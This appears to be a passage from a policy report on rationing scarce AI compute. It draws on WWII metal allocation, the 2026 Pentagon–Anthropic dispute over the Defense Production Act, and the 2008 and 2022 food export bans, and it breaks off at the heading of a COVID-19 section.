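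The agencies asked for 27 per cent more steel and 31 per cent more copper than the board expected to have, partly because they expected cuts and inflated their requests. Yet they did not pass on everything they received, and the tickets they issued for copper and aluminium came to less than the supply. This suggests that metal was no longer desperately short, although some agencies may have been holding it back for emergencies, which would be consistent with a shortage. Production figures also suggest that the shortage had eased. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October, and both then fell because orders fell.

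Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to a gold rush. The government paid well and financed new factories. Companies and workers rushed into war production, and output rose once the factories were ready. The Depression had also left plenty of unused capacity. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* reports that war production grew from 2 per cent of total output in 1939 to 40 per cent in 1943, and that most of the increase came from economic growth and lower civilian investment.

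The monthly figures are strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge in output. They are weaker evidence about whether it put metal into the right weapons, because an index of all munitions can rise even if the country is making too many tanks and too few landing craft. The historian Alan Milward thought landing craft would not have had enough steel without the plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's test does not cover the cuts that followed the feasibility dispute, most of which came before the plan took effect. Those cuts may have done more good than the rationing, since they stopped factories from starting work they could not finish.

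### An illustration with AI chips

Suppose the US government rationed AI chips in the same way, with logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging in place of the three metals. The quantities here are invented. Making 1,000 chips takes 40 wafers, 8,000 stacks of HBM and 1,000 packaging slots. For the next quarter, the government expects 40,000 wafers, 6.4 million stacks and 900,000 slots. The wafers would be enough for a million chips and the packaging for 900,000, but the HBM for only 800,000.

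Four claimants, for defence, frontier labs, cloud firms and science, ask for 1.2 million chips between them. If officials gave every request a top rating, factories would have top-rated orders for one and a half times what they could make. Under an allotment system, a committee might instead divide the inputs like this:

| Claimant (invented figures) | Chips requested | Chips allotted | Wafers | HBM stacks | Packaging slots |
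|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 150,000 | 120,000 | 4,800 | 960,000 | 120,000 |
| Frontier labs | 600,000 | 360,000 | 14,400 | 2,880,000 | 360,000 |
| Cloud firms | 400,000 | 280,000 | 11,200 | 2,240,000 | 280,000 |
| Science | 50,000 | 40,000 | 1,600 | 320,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 32,000 | 6,400,000 | 800,000 |

Each lab would pass its allotment to a chip designer such as Nvidia, which would pass it on to the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant. The committee would have to plan the three inputs together. If it rationed only wafers and handed out all 40,000, fabs would make dies for 200,000 chips that had no memory, much as wartime shipyards had steel for ships that lacked valves. If it planned all three, it could see that 8,000 wafers would be left over and offer that capacity to makers of other chips.

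Letting claimants decide how to use their shares also helps. Suppose the science claimant finds that many researchers can manage with four stacks of memory per chip instead of eight. It could then get 80,000 chips from its 320,000 stacks, using 1,600 of the spare wafers and 40,000 of the spare packaging slots. A central office handling every chip order in the country would probably miss this option.

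Claimants for rationed chips would have the same reasons to exaggerate as the wartime agencies. The office that distributed aluminium to aircraft makers appears to have kept a "double set of books" for the plan's first two quarters, overstating its needs to get a larger share. Frontier labs also rent many of their chips from cloud firms, so a lab and its cloud provider could both claim the same chips. The wartime claimants were government agencies that requested metal for their contractors. If chips were rationed the same way, a government department would have to argue for the labs' share, and a rival state might then find it harder to believe that a lab's new cluster was just a private investment.

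### Where the comparison fails

Besides controlling the supply of metal, the War Production Board could tell mills which shapes to produce and make any manufacturer in the country accept a war order. The United States imported some raw materials, including copper from Chile, and coordinated supplies with Britain, but most of the mills that filled the orders were American. AI chips depend mostly on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets a president impose priority ratings and allocations on American industry, but it gives no authority over factories in Taiwan. The government could decide who gets finished chips when they arrive, but it would have much less control over how many arrive.

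The plan would also help little if supply halted. If 90 per cent of the supply in the example disappeared, 80,000 chips would be left for the quarter, barely half of what defence alone had requested. The government would then care much more about the chips already running in data centres. The metals plan has no good equivalent for those, because steel stays in a ship's hull, while a chip that trains a model today can do other work tomorrow. The closest equivalent would be to ration hours on existing clusters.

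In a milder shortage, rationing might matter more for chips than it did for metals. The wartime shortage had eased by the time the plan was fully running, because new mills and factories opened quickly. New fabs take years to build, so a chip rationing system would have longer to make a difference, or to do damage if it were a bad one.

The hardest part to copy would be deciding whose needs matter most. Wartime planners argued over whether landing craft should come before escort ships, but they could count how many of each an invasion needed and when. They could also check a shipyard's request against the drawings of the ship, and a yard that got 85 per cent of its steel could build roughly 85 per cent of its ships. A training run is harder to judge because even the lab doesn't know how good a model will be before training it. With 85 per cent of the chips it wanted, a lab might finish a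 few weeks late with an equally good model, or it might lose its lead. Officials would also have no equivalent of a ship's drawings to check a lab's request against, and a lab can nearly always find a use for more chips. If they could not judge the requests, they might base each company's share on its past purchases, which would favour the companies that already had the most chips.

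## Government claims on data centres and AI labs: the Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

On 24 February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic unless it supplied its Claude models on the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on how the military used Claude, not more compute, so the dispute was not about a chip shortage. But in a chip supply crisis, officials who wanted control of a lab or its data centres would probably use the same law, and the dispute showed that its limits are unclear.

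### What each side wanted

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted on being allowed to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The Pentagon held that a private vendor should not decide how the military uses a tool it has bought.

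It was never clear what Hegseth would have ordered. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers two possibilities. The first is an order to supply Claude without the restrictions in the contract. The government could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the DPA's broad wording slightly favours the government here.

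The government would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the DPA lets the government force a company to make something it does not normally make, but the Act doesn't clearly grant that power. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's training decisions count as protected speech. When the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one federal judge refused to order this. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, and the DPA would have given it a stronger case.

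### How the dispute reached the courts

Amodei refused the terms, and Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Within a week, Hegseth had gone from treating Claude as essential to national defence to treating it as a danger. A month later the military was still using Claude to support the bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

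The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that Anthropic won four of its five claims, including the claim that the government had punished it for its public statements. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also treated the DPA threat as evidence against the government, because officials who feared sabotage would have been unlikely to try to force Anthropic to supply more of its technology.

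The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military tasks. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

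On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. The request was still pending in the latest reports, so Anthropic entered December 2026 excluded from Pentagon work under one law, although it had won its case under the other.

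Neither court decided what the DPA would have allowed, and a threat can work without a court ruling. Other leading labs had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth met Amodei. This gave the Pentagon other suppliers and made Anthropic easier to drop. If chip supplies halted, the other labs might have no chips to spare, and a government that could not replace a lab would have more reason to compel it.

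### Priority orders and allocation of cloud capacity

A government can take control of compute by degrees. It can put itself ahead of a company's other customers, decide who gets the company's services, take over its equipment, buy part of the company or own it outright. In the United States, the legal basis gets weaker as the government takes more.

Title I of the DPA covers the first two steps. With a priority rating, the Pentagon could make a cloud company reserve chips for it before serving other customers. The Pentagon uses this power regularly, including for software. By default, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

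Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. On its face, this would let him reserve 30 per cent of every large cloud company's AI chips for defence work, or for a chosen lab. The government used the power to ration metals in the Korean War, much as it had under the Controlled Materials Plan. It has barely used the power since, except in orders covering vaccines and medical supplies during the pandemic. Courts have therefore had few chances to define the power's limits, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers from vague laws.

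Scarcity makes allocation easier to justify. Before controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without appreciable hardship for civilian buyers (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). In the 2026 shortage, a company could have argued that the Pentagon was able to buy the compute it needed, but that argument would be much harder to make after a supply halt.

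A cloud company that filled a priority order would be paid, but the customers it displaced might get nothing. The DPA protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break a contract. In 1923, the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* that a buyer with a contract for cheap steel had no claim when the government took the steelmaker's whole output in the First World War. A lab that rents its chips could therefore lose months of training and be owed no compensation, while a lab that owned its clusters would be better protected.

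Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026. The stopgap law Trump signed on 3 September moved the date from 30 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026; The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). Another short extension is quite possible, since government funding runs out on the same day and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a further stopgap among Congress's main options. But Congress missed the September 2025 deadline and renewed the Act only in November (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

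A House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also let the government control a material's civilian distribution for only one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no version by August. The time limit could matter a great deal for chips, because rationing would have to end after about 18 months, before a fab begun at the start of the shortage could open.

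### Requisition

The original DPA also had a Title II, which let the president requisition equipment and facilities if the need was urgent and he had tried other ways to meet it. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, and today's Act has only Titles I, III and VII. The president can still use the Act to direct what a data centre does, but not to take it from its owner.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* makes it difficult for a president to seize a computing cluster without a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that a steel shortage would endanger American troops. Title II of the Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property, but the government's lawyers called its procedures too cumbersome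 and admitted that Truman had not followed them. The court ruled against him six to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize the mills. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress has since let Title II lapse, so a president who seized a cluster today would have to explain why he could still use that power.

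Under narrower laws, the president can still take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces and, in a war or threat of war, take control of communications facilities. Congress wrote both laws long before AI data centres existed, and the courts would have to decide whether they apply to them. The government would have a better case in a declared war than in a shortage caused by a trade dispute.

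Even with legal authority, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property, which normally means its market value. At the late-2025 rental price of about $4 an hour per chip, using 100,000 H200s for a year would cost about $3.5 billion, and in a halt the price would be much higher. The government might not owe the whole increase. In *United States v. Cors*, a 1949 case about a tugboat the Army had requisitioned, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for a rise in value caused by its own wartime demand. But the government's demand for chips would be hard to separate from that of private companies, which would also be desperate for them.

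In another 1949 case, *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States*, the Army took over a laundry for several years, and the court ruled that the owner could also claim for lost customers. A lab without its clusters for a year might lose most of its customers, so its claim could far exceed the rent on the chips.

### Equity stakes and full ownership

The government can avoid a dispute over seizure if a company agrees to sell it shares. In August 2025 it took just under 10 per cent of Intel, the largest American chipmaker with its own fabs, for $8.9 billion. The money came from federal awards that Intel had not yet received, mostly subsidies under the CHIPS Act. Intel agreed, but under pressure, as Trump had demanded its chief executive's resignation two weeks earlier. It was unclear whether the CHIPS Act let officials exchange subsidies for shares.

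The government's stake in Intel gave it little control. The government got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters, but it received an option to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its fabs, which made selling them less attractive. Intel warned investors that government ownership could damage its business abroad, which brought in 76 per cent of its revenue. An AI lab with many foreign customers would run a similar risk.

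The DPA's Title III can pay for stakes in companies as well as loans and purchases. In April 2026 Trump declared the capacity to process, store and transport natural gas essential to national defence, which opened this money to energy projects. A similar determination covers oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that by October the administration was funding a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

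Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties keep expanding the definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. The energy projects support his point, and a president who considers a gas pipeline essential to defence could easily say the same of a data centre. But Title III only lets the government offer money. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the DPA in its 2027 budget, roughly 3 per cent of companies' annual spending on AI chips and data centres. That could buy a few clusters or a stake in a lab, but not the whole industry. The next Congress may also be less generous. Democrats, who were set to take control of both chambers, have promised to scrutinise the Pentagon's investments closely, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*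 (2026).

Full ownership of an unwilling lab would almost certainly need a new law and a very large budget, but the government might not need full ownership. During the First World War, competing railway companies could not clear a backlog of freight, so President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law passed in 1916. Officials pooled the companies' freight cars and terminals, and Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their earnings before the takeover. The railways returned to private control in 1920. The government lost money, but it had combined the equipment of rival companies without buying them. Congress could pass a similar law for computing clusters.

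### What China and Germany allow

China's government has much broader powers. Under its 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law, once the state declares a mobilisation, companies and individuals must let it requisition their property, including equipment and facilities. The state can also take control of whole industries, such as telecommunications and information networks. It must return what it takes and compensate owners for losses, but a Chinese company could not expect a court to stop a seizure the way the US Supreme Court stopped Truman's.

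Beijing already has so much influence over compute that it may not need to use the law. State-owned telecoms companies run many of the country's data centres, and state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. Officials have already asked those companies about their need for H200s, which is part of what a rationing office would do.

China would also gain more than the United States from pooling its chips. The five largest labs probably averaged less than a tenth of the world's compute each, and all of China had only about a tenth. To match a typical leading American lab, China would have to commit nearly all its chips to one project, which would be difficult because they have many owners and chips from different makers are incompatible. If it tried anyway, American officials might see the project as preparation for a military contest and want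 to merge their own labs.

Germany used emergency powers in 2022, when Russia was cutting off its gas. In May it amended its Energy Security Act so that the government could put essential energy companies under a trustee and, as a last resort, expropriate them. In September it used the law to put the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under a trustee. The subsidiaries owned about 12 per cent of the country's refining capacity. Rosneft kept its shares but lost control of the business. Germany also nationalised Uniper, a gas importer that was losing billions replacing Russian gas, but did so by agreement with its Finnish majority owner.

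State control can make business partners more willing to deal with a company. Banks and suppliers had become reluctant to deal with Rosneft's subsidiaries because of their Russian owner, and Germany made the subsidiaries easier to work with by placing them under a trustee. But when the Dutch government intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China responded by blocking the company's exports. An American seizure of an AI lab would be unlikely to reassure suppliers as the German trusteeship did, because they are already willing to deal with the labs' owners.

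### Whether to merge frontier labs in a supply halt

Some people expected governments to take over AI labs even without a chip crisis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build human-level AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued later that year that a single Western project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. A halt in chip supplies would strengthen parts of both arguments.

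The main reason to merge labs is to give one of them more compute. At the recent pace of growth, a typical lab can double its compute in about nine months by buying its share of new chips. Merging two equal labs also doubles compute, so it saves about nine months. Merging five would save about 20 months. If the supply of new chips halted, no lab could get the same result by waiting, so a merger would become much more valuable. Merging would also stop labs from spending scarce compute on very similar training runs.

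In practice the gain would be smaller. The merged lab would still have to serve its existing customers or abandon them. Labs also use different chips, including Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's, and software written for one type often needs a lot of work to run well on another. Clusters that are far apart are harder to use together for a single training run. And if the merged lab chose the wrong approach, no American rival of similar size would be trying a different one.

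Staff could be a bigger problem, because the government can requisition chips but can't force researchers to work for it. Some would leave rather than build weapons or apply for a security clearance. Losing them would be especially harmful during a halt in chip supply, when a lab can't add chips and has to improve mainly by using its existing ones more efficiently. But researchers who left would have trouble finding compute elsewhere, so more might stay than in normal times, although those who stay for lack of alternatives may not do their best work.

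Foreign suppliers' response would depend on how complete the halt was. If nothing was arriving from Taiwan or South Korea, a threat to stop deliveries would have little effect at first. If Taiwan's fabs had stopped but SK Hynix and Samsung were still shipping memory, a seizure that led South Korea to restrict exports could deprive the United States of some of the few new chips it was still getting. Rebuilding production would also require Dutch machines and TSMC's engineers. A foreign government might also take control of American-owned data centres in its country.

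The risk of concentrated power would also grow. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a private company, and the Pentagon could turn to its competitors. If the government ran the only lab with enough chips to train a leading model, no outside company could refuse a use it considered dangerous. A new company could normally buy chips and eventually compete with the state's lab, but it would have none to buy during a halt in chip supply.

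Labs could also share compute voluntarily. A section of the DPA that doesn't expire gives competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they coordinate for national defence. Trump invoked it in June 2026 so that arms makers could work together on munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Labs might lend one another chips for particular projects, though the leading lab would have little reason to help its rivals catch up.

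For the first months of a halt, allocating cloud capacity looks better than a merger. Suppose again that the world has 100 units of compute, 72 of them in the United States, and that the five largest labs use 50. Even if all 50 were in the United States, 22 units there would be serving other users. If a leading lab had 10 units, the government could double that lab's compute by giving it 10 of those 22, without taking any from another lab or changing anyone's employer. The cloud companies would want payment, and their advertising and business customers would lose service. But the government could return the capacity when new chips arrived, while rebuilding a merged lab after its staff had left would be much harder.

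## Food export bans in 2007–08 and 2022

A government that fears a shortage can stop supplies from leaving the country. Several Asian governments did this with rice in 2007 and 2008. Their protective bans aimed to keep food cheap at home, whereas a coercive export control aims to put pressure on the country that loses the supply. The world price of rice tripled in six months even though supplies were plentiful. Governments restricted food exports again in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

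### How the price of rice tripled

The price of benchmark Thai rice rose from $335 a tonne in October 2007 to more than $1,000 by April 2008. David Dawe and Tom Slayton, in a chapter of *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (Prakash, 2011), found that a rice shortage did not cause the rise. Production was growing, stocks were steady relative to consumption, and countries traded 20 per cent more rice in the first four months of 2008 than a year earlier. But oil, wheat and maize had become more expensive, which made governments nervous about food.

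India acted first. Slayton (2009), in *Rice Crisis Forensics*, traces its decision to restrict rice exports to a poor wheat crop in 2006, which forced the country to import 6.7 million tonnes of wheat. Opposition politicians attacked the government over the imports, and elections were approaching. The government decided to buy less wheat abroad and keep more rice at home, so in October 2007 it banned exports of all rice except basmati. Three weeks later it replaced the ban with a minimum export price about $100 a tonne above what Pakistan was charging for similar rice. It raised the minimum twice and then returned to a full ban on 1 April 2008. India had supplied 5.3 million of the 32.1 million tonnes of rice traded internationally in 2007.

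Vietnam stopped new rice export sales in February 2008, after a cold spell damaged crops in the north. Its main southern harvest was then the largest ever, but the government kept extending the ban until June. Together, India and Vietnam had supplied about a third of the world's rice exports.

The Philippines, the largest rice importer, made the crisis much worse. It expected 622,000 tonnes from Vietnam in the first quarter but received about 321,000, so government stocks fell to eight days' supply, roughly half the normal level. Its food agency bought rice in a series of huge public tenders, paying $481 a tonne for Vietnamese rice in January, $716 in March and $1,200 in April. In March it accepted every offer, although the prices were about $150 above the market. President Arroyo also announced a May tender before the April one had taken place, so sellers knew that the agency would soon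 buy more. Police raided warehouses to catch speculators, and rice mills closed because their owners feared being imprisoned for holding even normal stocks.

Others started hoarding too. Malaysia planned to raise its reserve from two weeks' supply to three months'. In Ho Chi Minh City, traders who normally dealt in other goods began buying rice, and the price doubled in two days. Dawe and Slayton call this "rational panic", because buying early makes sense for anyone who expects everyone else to do the same. Thailand, the largest exporter, prevented a worse crisis by shipping about three million tonnes more than usual. But its ministers talked about restricting exports and forming a cartel, and the government left 2.1 million tonnes in its warehouses.

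### The rice in Japan's warehouses

Japan had more than 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice that it did not want. Its commitments at the World Trade Organization (WTO) obliged it to import rice from the United States, which it could not re-export without American permission, according to the American public radio station KBIA (2011). On 9 May 2008, Slayton and the economist Peter Timmer proposed that Japan, China and Thailand release their rice stocks. Members of Congress took up the idea, and on 13 May the US government said it would not object to Japan selling. *Rice Prices Tumble But Remain Out of Reach for Many* (Timmer 2008) reports that the Thai rice price had fallen about 25 per cent from its peak by 28 May.

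Very little of the Japanese rice left Japan. The country announced that it would sell 250,000 tonnes to the Philippines, and its prime minister later promised to release more than 300,000 tonnes. But Slayton found that Japan shipped less than 117,000 tonnes of rice as food aid in 2008, less than in 2007. Even the whole stock would have covered only about 17 days of world trade. The prospect of a release could still lower prices because many buyers were holding extra rice in case it became more expensive. Once they expected the price to fall, they had a reason to sell, or at least to stop buying.

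Slayton and Timmer were judging the success of their own proposal, and there were other reasons for the fall in rice prices. The Philippines' May tender had failed eight days before the American announcement. Only one seller made an offer, without the required government guarantee, and the Philippines said it would stop buying for a while. In June Vietnam lifted its ban, and farmers in several countries were growing more rice because of the high price. The news about Japan probably only made prices fall sooner, but that mattered a great deal to people spending half their income on rice.

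### The restrictions of 2022

Unlike the rice crisis, the food crisis of 2022 began with a real loss of supply. Russia and Ukraine had provided more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and the Russian invasion in February closed Ukraine's main ports. The International Food Policy Research Institute found that the number of countries restricting food exports rose from three to 16 by early April. Their measures covered about 17 per cent of all internationally traded calories.

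Indonesia, which supplies more than half of the palm oil traded internationally, banned its palm oil exports in late April to lower the price of cooking oil at home. Storage tanks filled up, farmers struggled to sell their palm fruit, and the government lifted the ban after less than four weeks. In May, weeks after offering to replace some of the missing Ukrainian grain, India banned wheat exports because a heatwave had damaged its crop.

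The 2022 restrictions did not lead to another panic on the scale of 2008. New harvests and a July agreement that reopened some Ukrainian ports helped return wheat prices to roughly their pre-invasion level by late summer. Rice stayed fairly cheap that spring, probably in part because India did not restrict rice exports until September.

### The multiplier

When the world price of a food rises, exporting countries restrict sales to protect their own consumers. This raises the world price further, which gives other governments a reason to impose restrictions of their own. Suppose bad weather raises the price by 10 per cent, and every 10 per cent rise provokes restrictions that add another 4 per cent. The first restrictions add 4 per cent, the response to those adds 1.6, the next adds 0.64, and so on. The total approaches

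10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 per cent.

The price therefore rises two thirds more than it would have from the weather alone. The result depends heavily on how strongly governments respond. If each 10 per cent rise led to restrictions that added another 8 per cent, the total rise would be 50 per cent.

Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, derive the same multiplier from a model in which people mind losses more than they value gains. When the world price rises above what consumers are used to, each government taxes exports by exactly the difference, so the price at home does not change. Suppose the usual price is $100, bad weather alone would raise it to $110, and each dollar of tax adds 40 cents to the world price. The tax and the world price then rise together until the tax is $16.70 and the world price is $116.70.

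Importers add to the problem when they cut tariffs or subsidise food, because their consumers then buy more than they would at the full world price. If every exporter and importer tried to keep its home price fixed, the model would have no stable world price. *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2011) compares this to a stadium where everyone stands up to see better and nobody gets a better view.

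### How much of the rise governments caused

Martin and Anderson estimated how much trade policy contributed to the price rises between 2005 and 2008 by comparing each country's domestic prices with world prices. If a government blocks exports while the world price rises, its domestic price falls relative to the world price. For rice, the average ratio of domestic to world prices fell by 46 per cent, from 1.33 to 0.72. They treated this as a 46 per cent increase in the world price, which rose by 127 per cent in total. Other causes must then have raised it by about 55 per cent, since 1.46 × 1.55 is roughly 2.27. Trade policy accounts for 45 per cent of the sum of the two increases. The same method gives almost 30 per cent for wheat.

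The estimate for rice could be too low. If home prices had stayed the same, a 46 per cent fall in the ratio would mean that the world price had risen by 85 per cent (1/0.54 = 1.85). But the estimate could be too high, because home prices often follow world prices with a delay even when governments do nothing, and the method counts that delay as an effect of policy. Martin and Anderson also warn that their recent figures for developing countries are less reliable than the older ones. A later estimate, cited by the Indian business school IIMA (2023), attributes up to 60 per cent of the 2008 rice spike to trade policy. It seems safe to say that governments caused a large part of the rise, but the exact share is uncertain.

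Giordani and colleagues tested whether governments respond to one another's food trade measures. They collected 281 measures affecting 33 food products in 77 countries between 2008 and 2011, and checked month by month which governments were restricting exports or making imports easier. A government was more likely to have such a measure on a product when other governments' measures covered more of the world trade in that product. Each extra percentage point of trade covered raised the probability by 0.05 to 0.6 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The price itself mattered less after accounting for other governments' measures.

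Governments might also act at the same time because they are all reacting to the same bad harvest. The researchers therefore used rainfall in the main producing countries to isolate price changes caused by the weather. They also used upcoming elections in the main trading countries, and complaints about food-safety rules for similar products, to isolate changes in trade policy that had other causes. Governments' measures were still linked after these adjustments. The researchers also found that each extra percentage point of trade covered by the measures raised the world price of staple foods by between 1.1 and 2.8 per cent.

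The researchers' use of elections is questionable. They argue that governments restrict exports less before elections because farmers lobby against restrictions, but India restricted its rice exports partly because elections were coming. Their records also consist mainly of measures taken after the 2008 financial crisis, so the test is better evidence about the price rise of 2010–11 than about the rice panic. Still, it suggests that the pattern was not unique to rice.

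### Whether a ban protects people at home

The best argument for an export ban is that it can keep food affordable for the country's own poor, and there is some evidence that India's did. By July 2008, Indian shops were charging about 27 per cent more for rice than a year earlier. In the Philippines, which had to buy on the world market, the increase had reached 60 per cent by June. Martin and Anderson also found that wheat prices rose much less in Asia than in other developing regions, which suggests that some governments did protect their consumers while prices elsewhere rose further. A government that answers to voters may well consider this trade-off worthwhile.

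Slayton judges the bans less favourably and blames much of India's price rise on the government, which had sharply increased the prices it guaranteed to farmers. It also kept the ban long after its warehouses were full. Vietnam's ban did not prevent the panic in Ho Chi Minh City, and it left exporters with large unsold stocks. The price that farmers received for unmilled rice then fell from $340 a tonne in May to less than $188 by the end of October. Because many farmers are poor too, a ban can help some poor people while hurting others. A government could instead give poor households cash or cheap food and let exports continue, but it would have to pay for this at once, while a ban costs it very little at first.

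### Why WTO rules did not stop the bans

The WTO's main treaty on trade in goods generally prohibits export bans and quotas, but Article XI allows temporary ones to prevent or relieve "critical shortages of foodstuffs or other products essential" to the exporting country. A government worried about food prices can easily claim such a shortage. The treaty does not prohibit export taxes, which can have the same effect as a ban if high enough. Under a separate agreement on agriculture, governments are supposed to announce food export restrictions and consider the needs of importing countries, but they do not have to change their plans.

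WTO enforcement is also too slow to stop export bans during a panic. A dispute normally takes more than a year, while the price of rice tripled in six months. Since the end of 2019, the WTO has had no working appeals body, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. In June 2022, members agreed not to restrict exports of food bought by the UN's World Food Programme for humanitarian aid, but the agreement did not protect commercial buyers.

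The words "other products essential" could also cover AI chips, or a government could instead invoke the treaty's national security exception. WTO rules would therefore probably do little to prevent a chip export ban.

### What a protective ban on chips would look like

Taiwan could cut the world's supply of advanced AI chips far more than India and Vietnam cut the supply of rice, but it has little reason to do so for its own consumers. India and Vietnam exported the rice their own people did not eat, whereas Taiwan and South Korea use only a small part of the AI chips and memory they produce. A ban would leave them with more chips than their data centres could hold. It would also hurt the United States, the country they most depend on. North American customers provide roughly three quarters of TSMC's revenue, and the United States sells Taiwan most of its weapons and keeps about 28,500 troops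 in South Korea. South Korea would have a better reason to hold back ordinary memory, which its own phone and car makers need.

The United States resembles India more closely, because it uses the most AI chips and is home to the companies that design most of them. Its January 2026 rule on the H200, which required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, was already a mild protective restriction. In a worse shortage, Washington could extend this condition to all exports. Other governments might then try to secure chips or inputs for their own companies.

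The multiplier would work differently for chips. When India stopped exporting rice, buyers turned to Thailand and drove up the price there, because Thai rice can replace Indian rice. Memory and logic dies can't replace each other, so if South Korea restricted its HBM, fabs in Taiwan would have fewer uses for their wafers, and wafer prices might even fall. A chain reaction could still happen between countries that make the same part, for example if buyers who lost South Korean memory turned to Micron and the US government then reserved Micron's output for American companies. If a country that makes a different part imposed the second restriction, it would more likely be retaliating than protecting its own supply.

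Panic buying carries over to chips more directly, since buyers who fear a shortage often place the same order with two suppliers in case one fails to deliver. A government that had publicly promised a national AI cluster might behave like the Philippines and announce that it would pay almost anything for them. Smaller, quieter purchases would alarm other buyers less.

No government is known to have a stockpile of AI chips large enough to calm such a market. In late 2026, the nearest equivalent to Japan's rice was probably the 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong, which their owners would likely need American permission to send elsewhere. Those chips equalled only about a week's growth in the world's compute at the recent pace. Some nervous buyers might still cancel extra orders if they heard the chips were being released, as rice buyers seem to have done after the news from Japan. The news would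 help much less if supply had halted, because buyers would be right to fear that chips were running out.

Building a reserve during a shortage would make the shortage worse, as Malaysia's attempt to stockpile rice threatened to do. A government could instead buy during a glut, when chips are cheaper and manufacturers would welcome another customer. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the government would have to keep replacing them. Gallium would be much easier to store because it doesn't become outdated, but a gallium reserve would help only if the crisis began with a gallium shortage.

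## Vaccines and protective equipment in the COVID-19 pandemic

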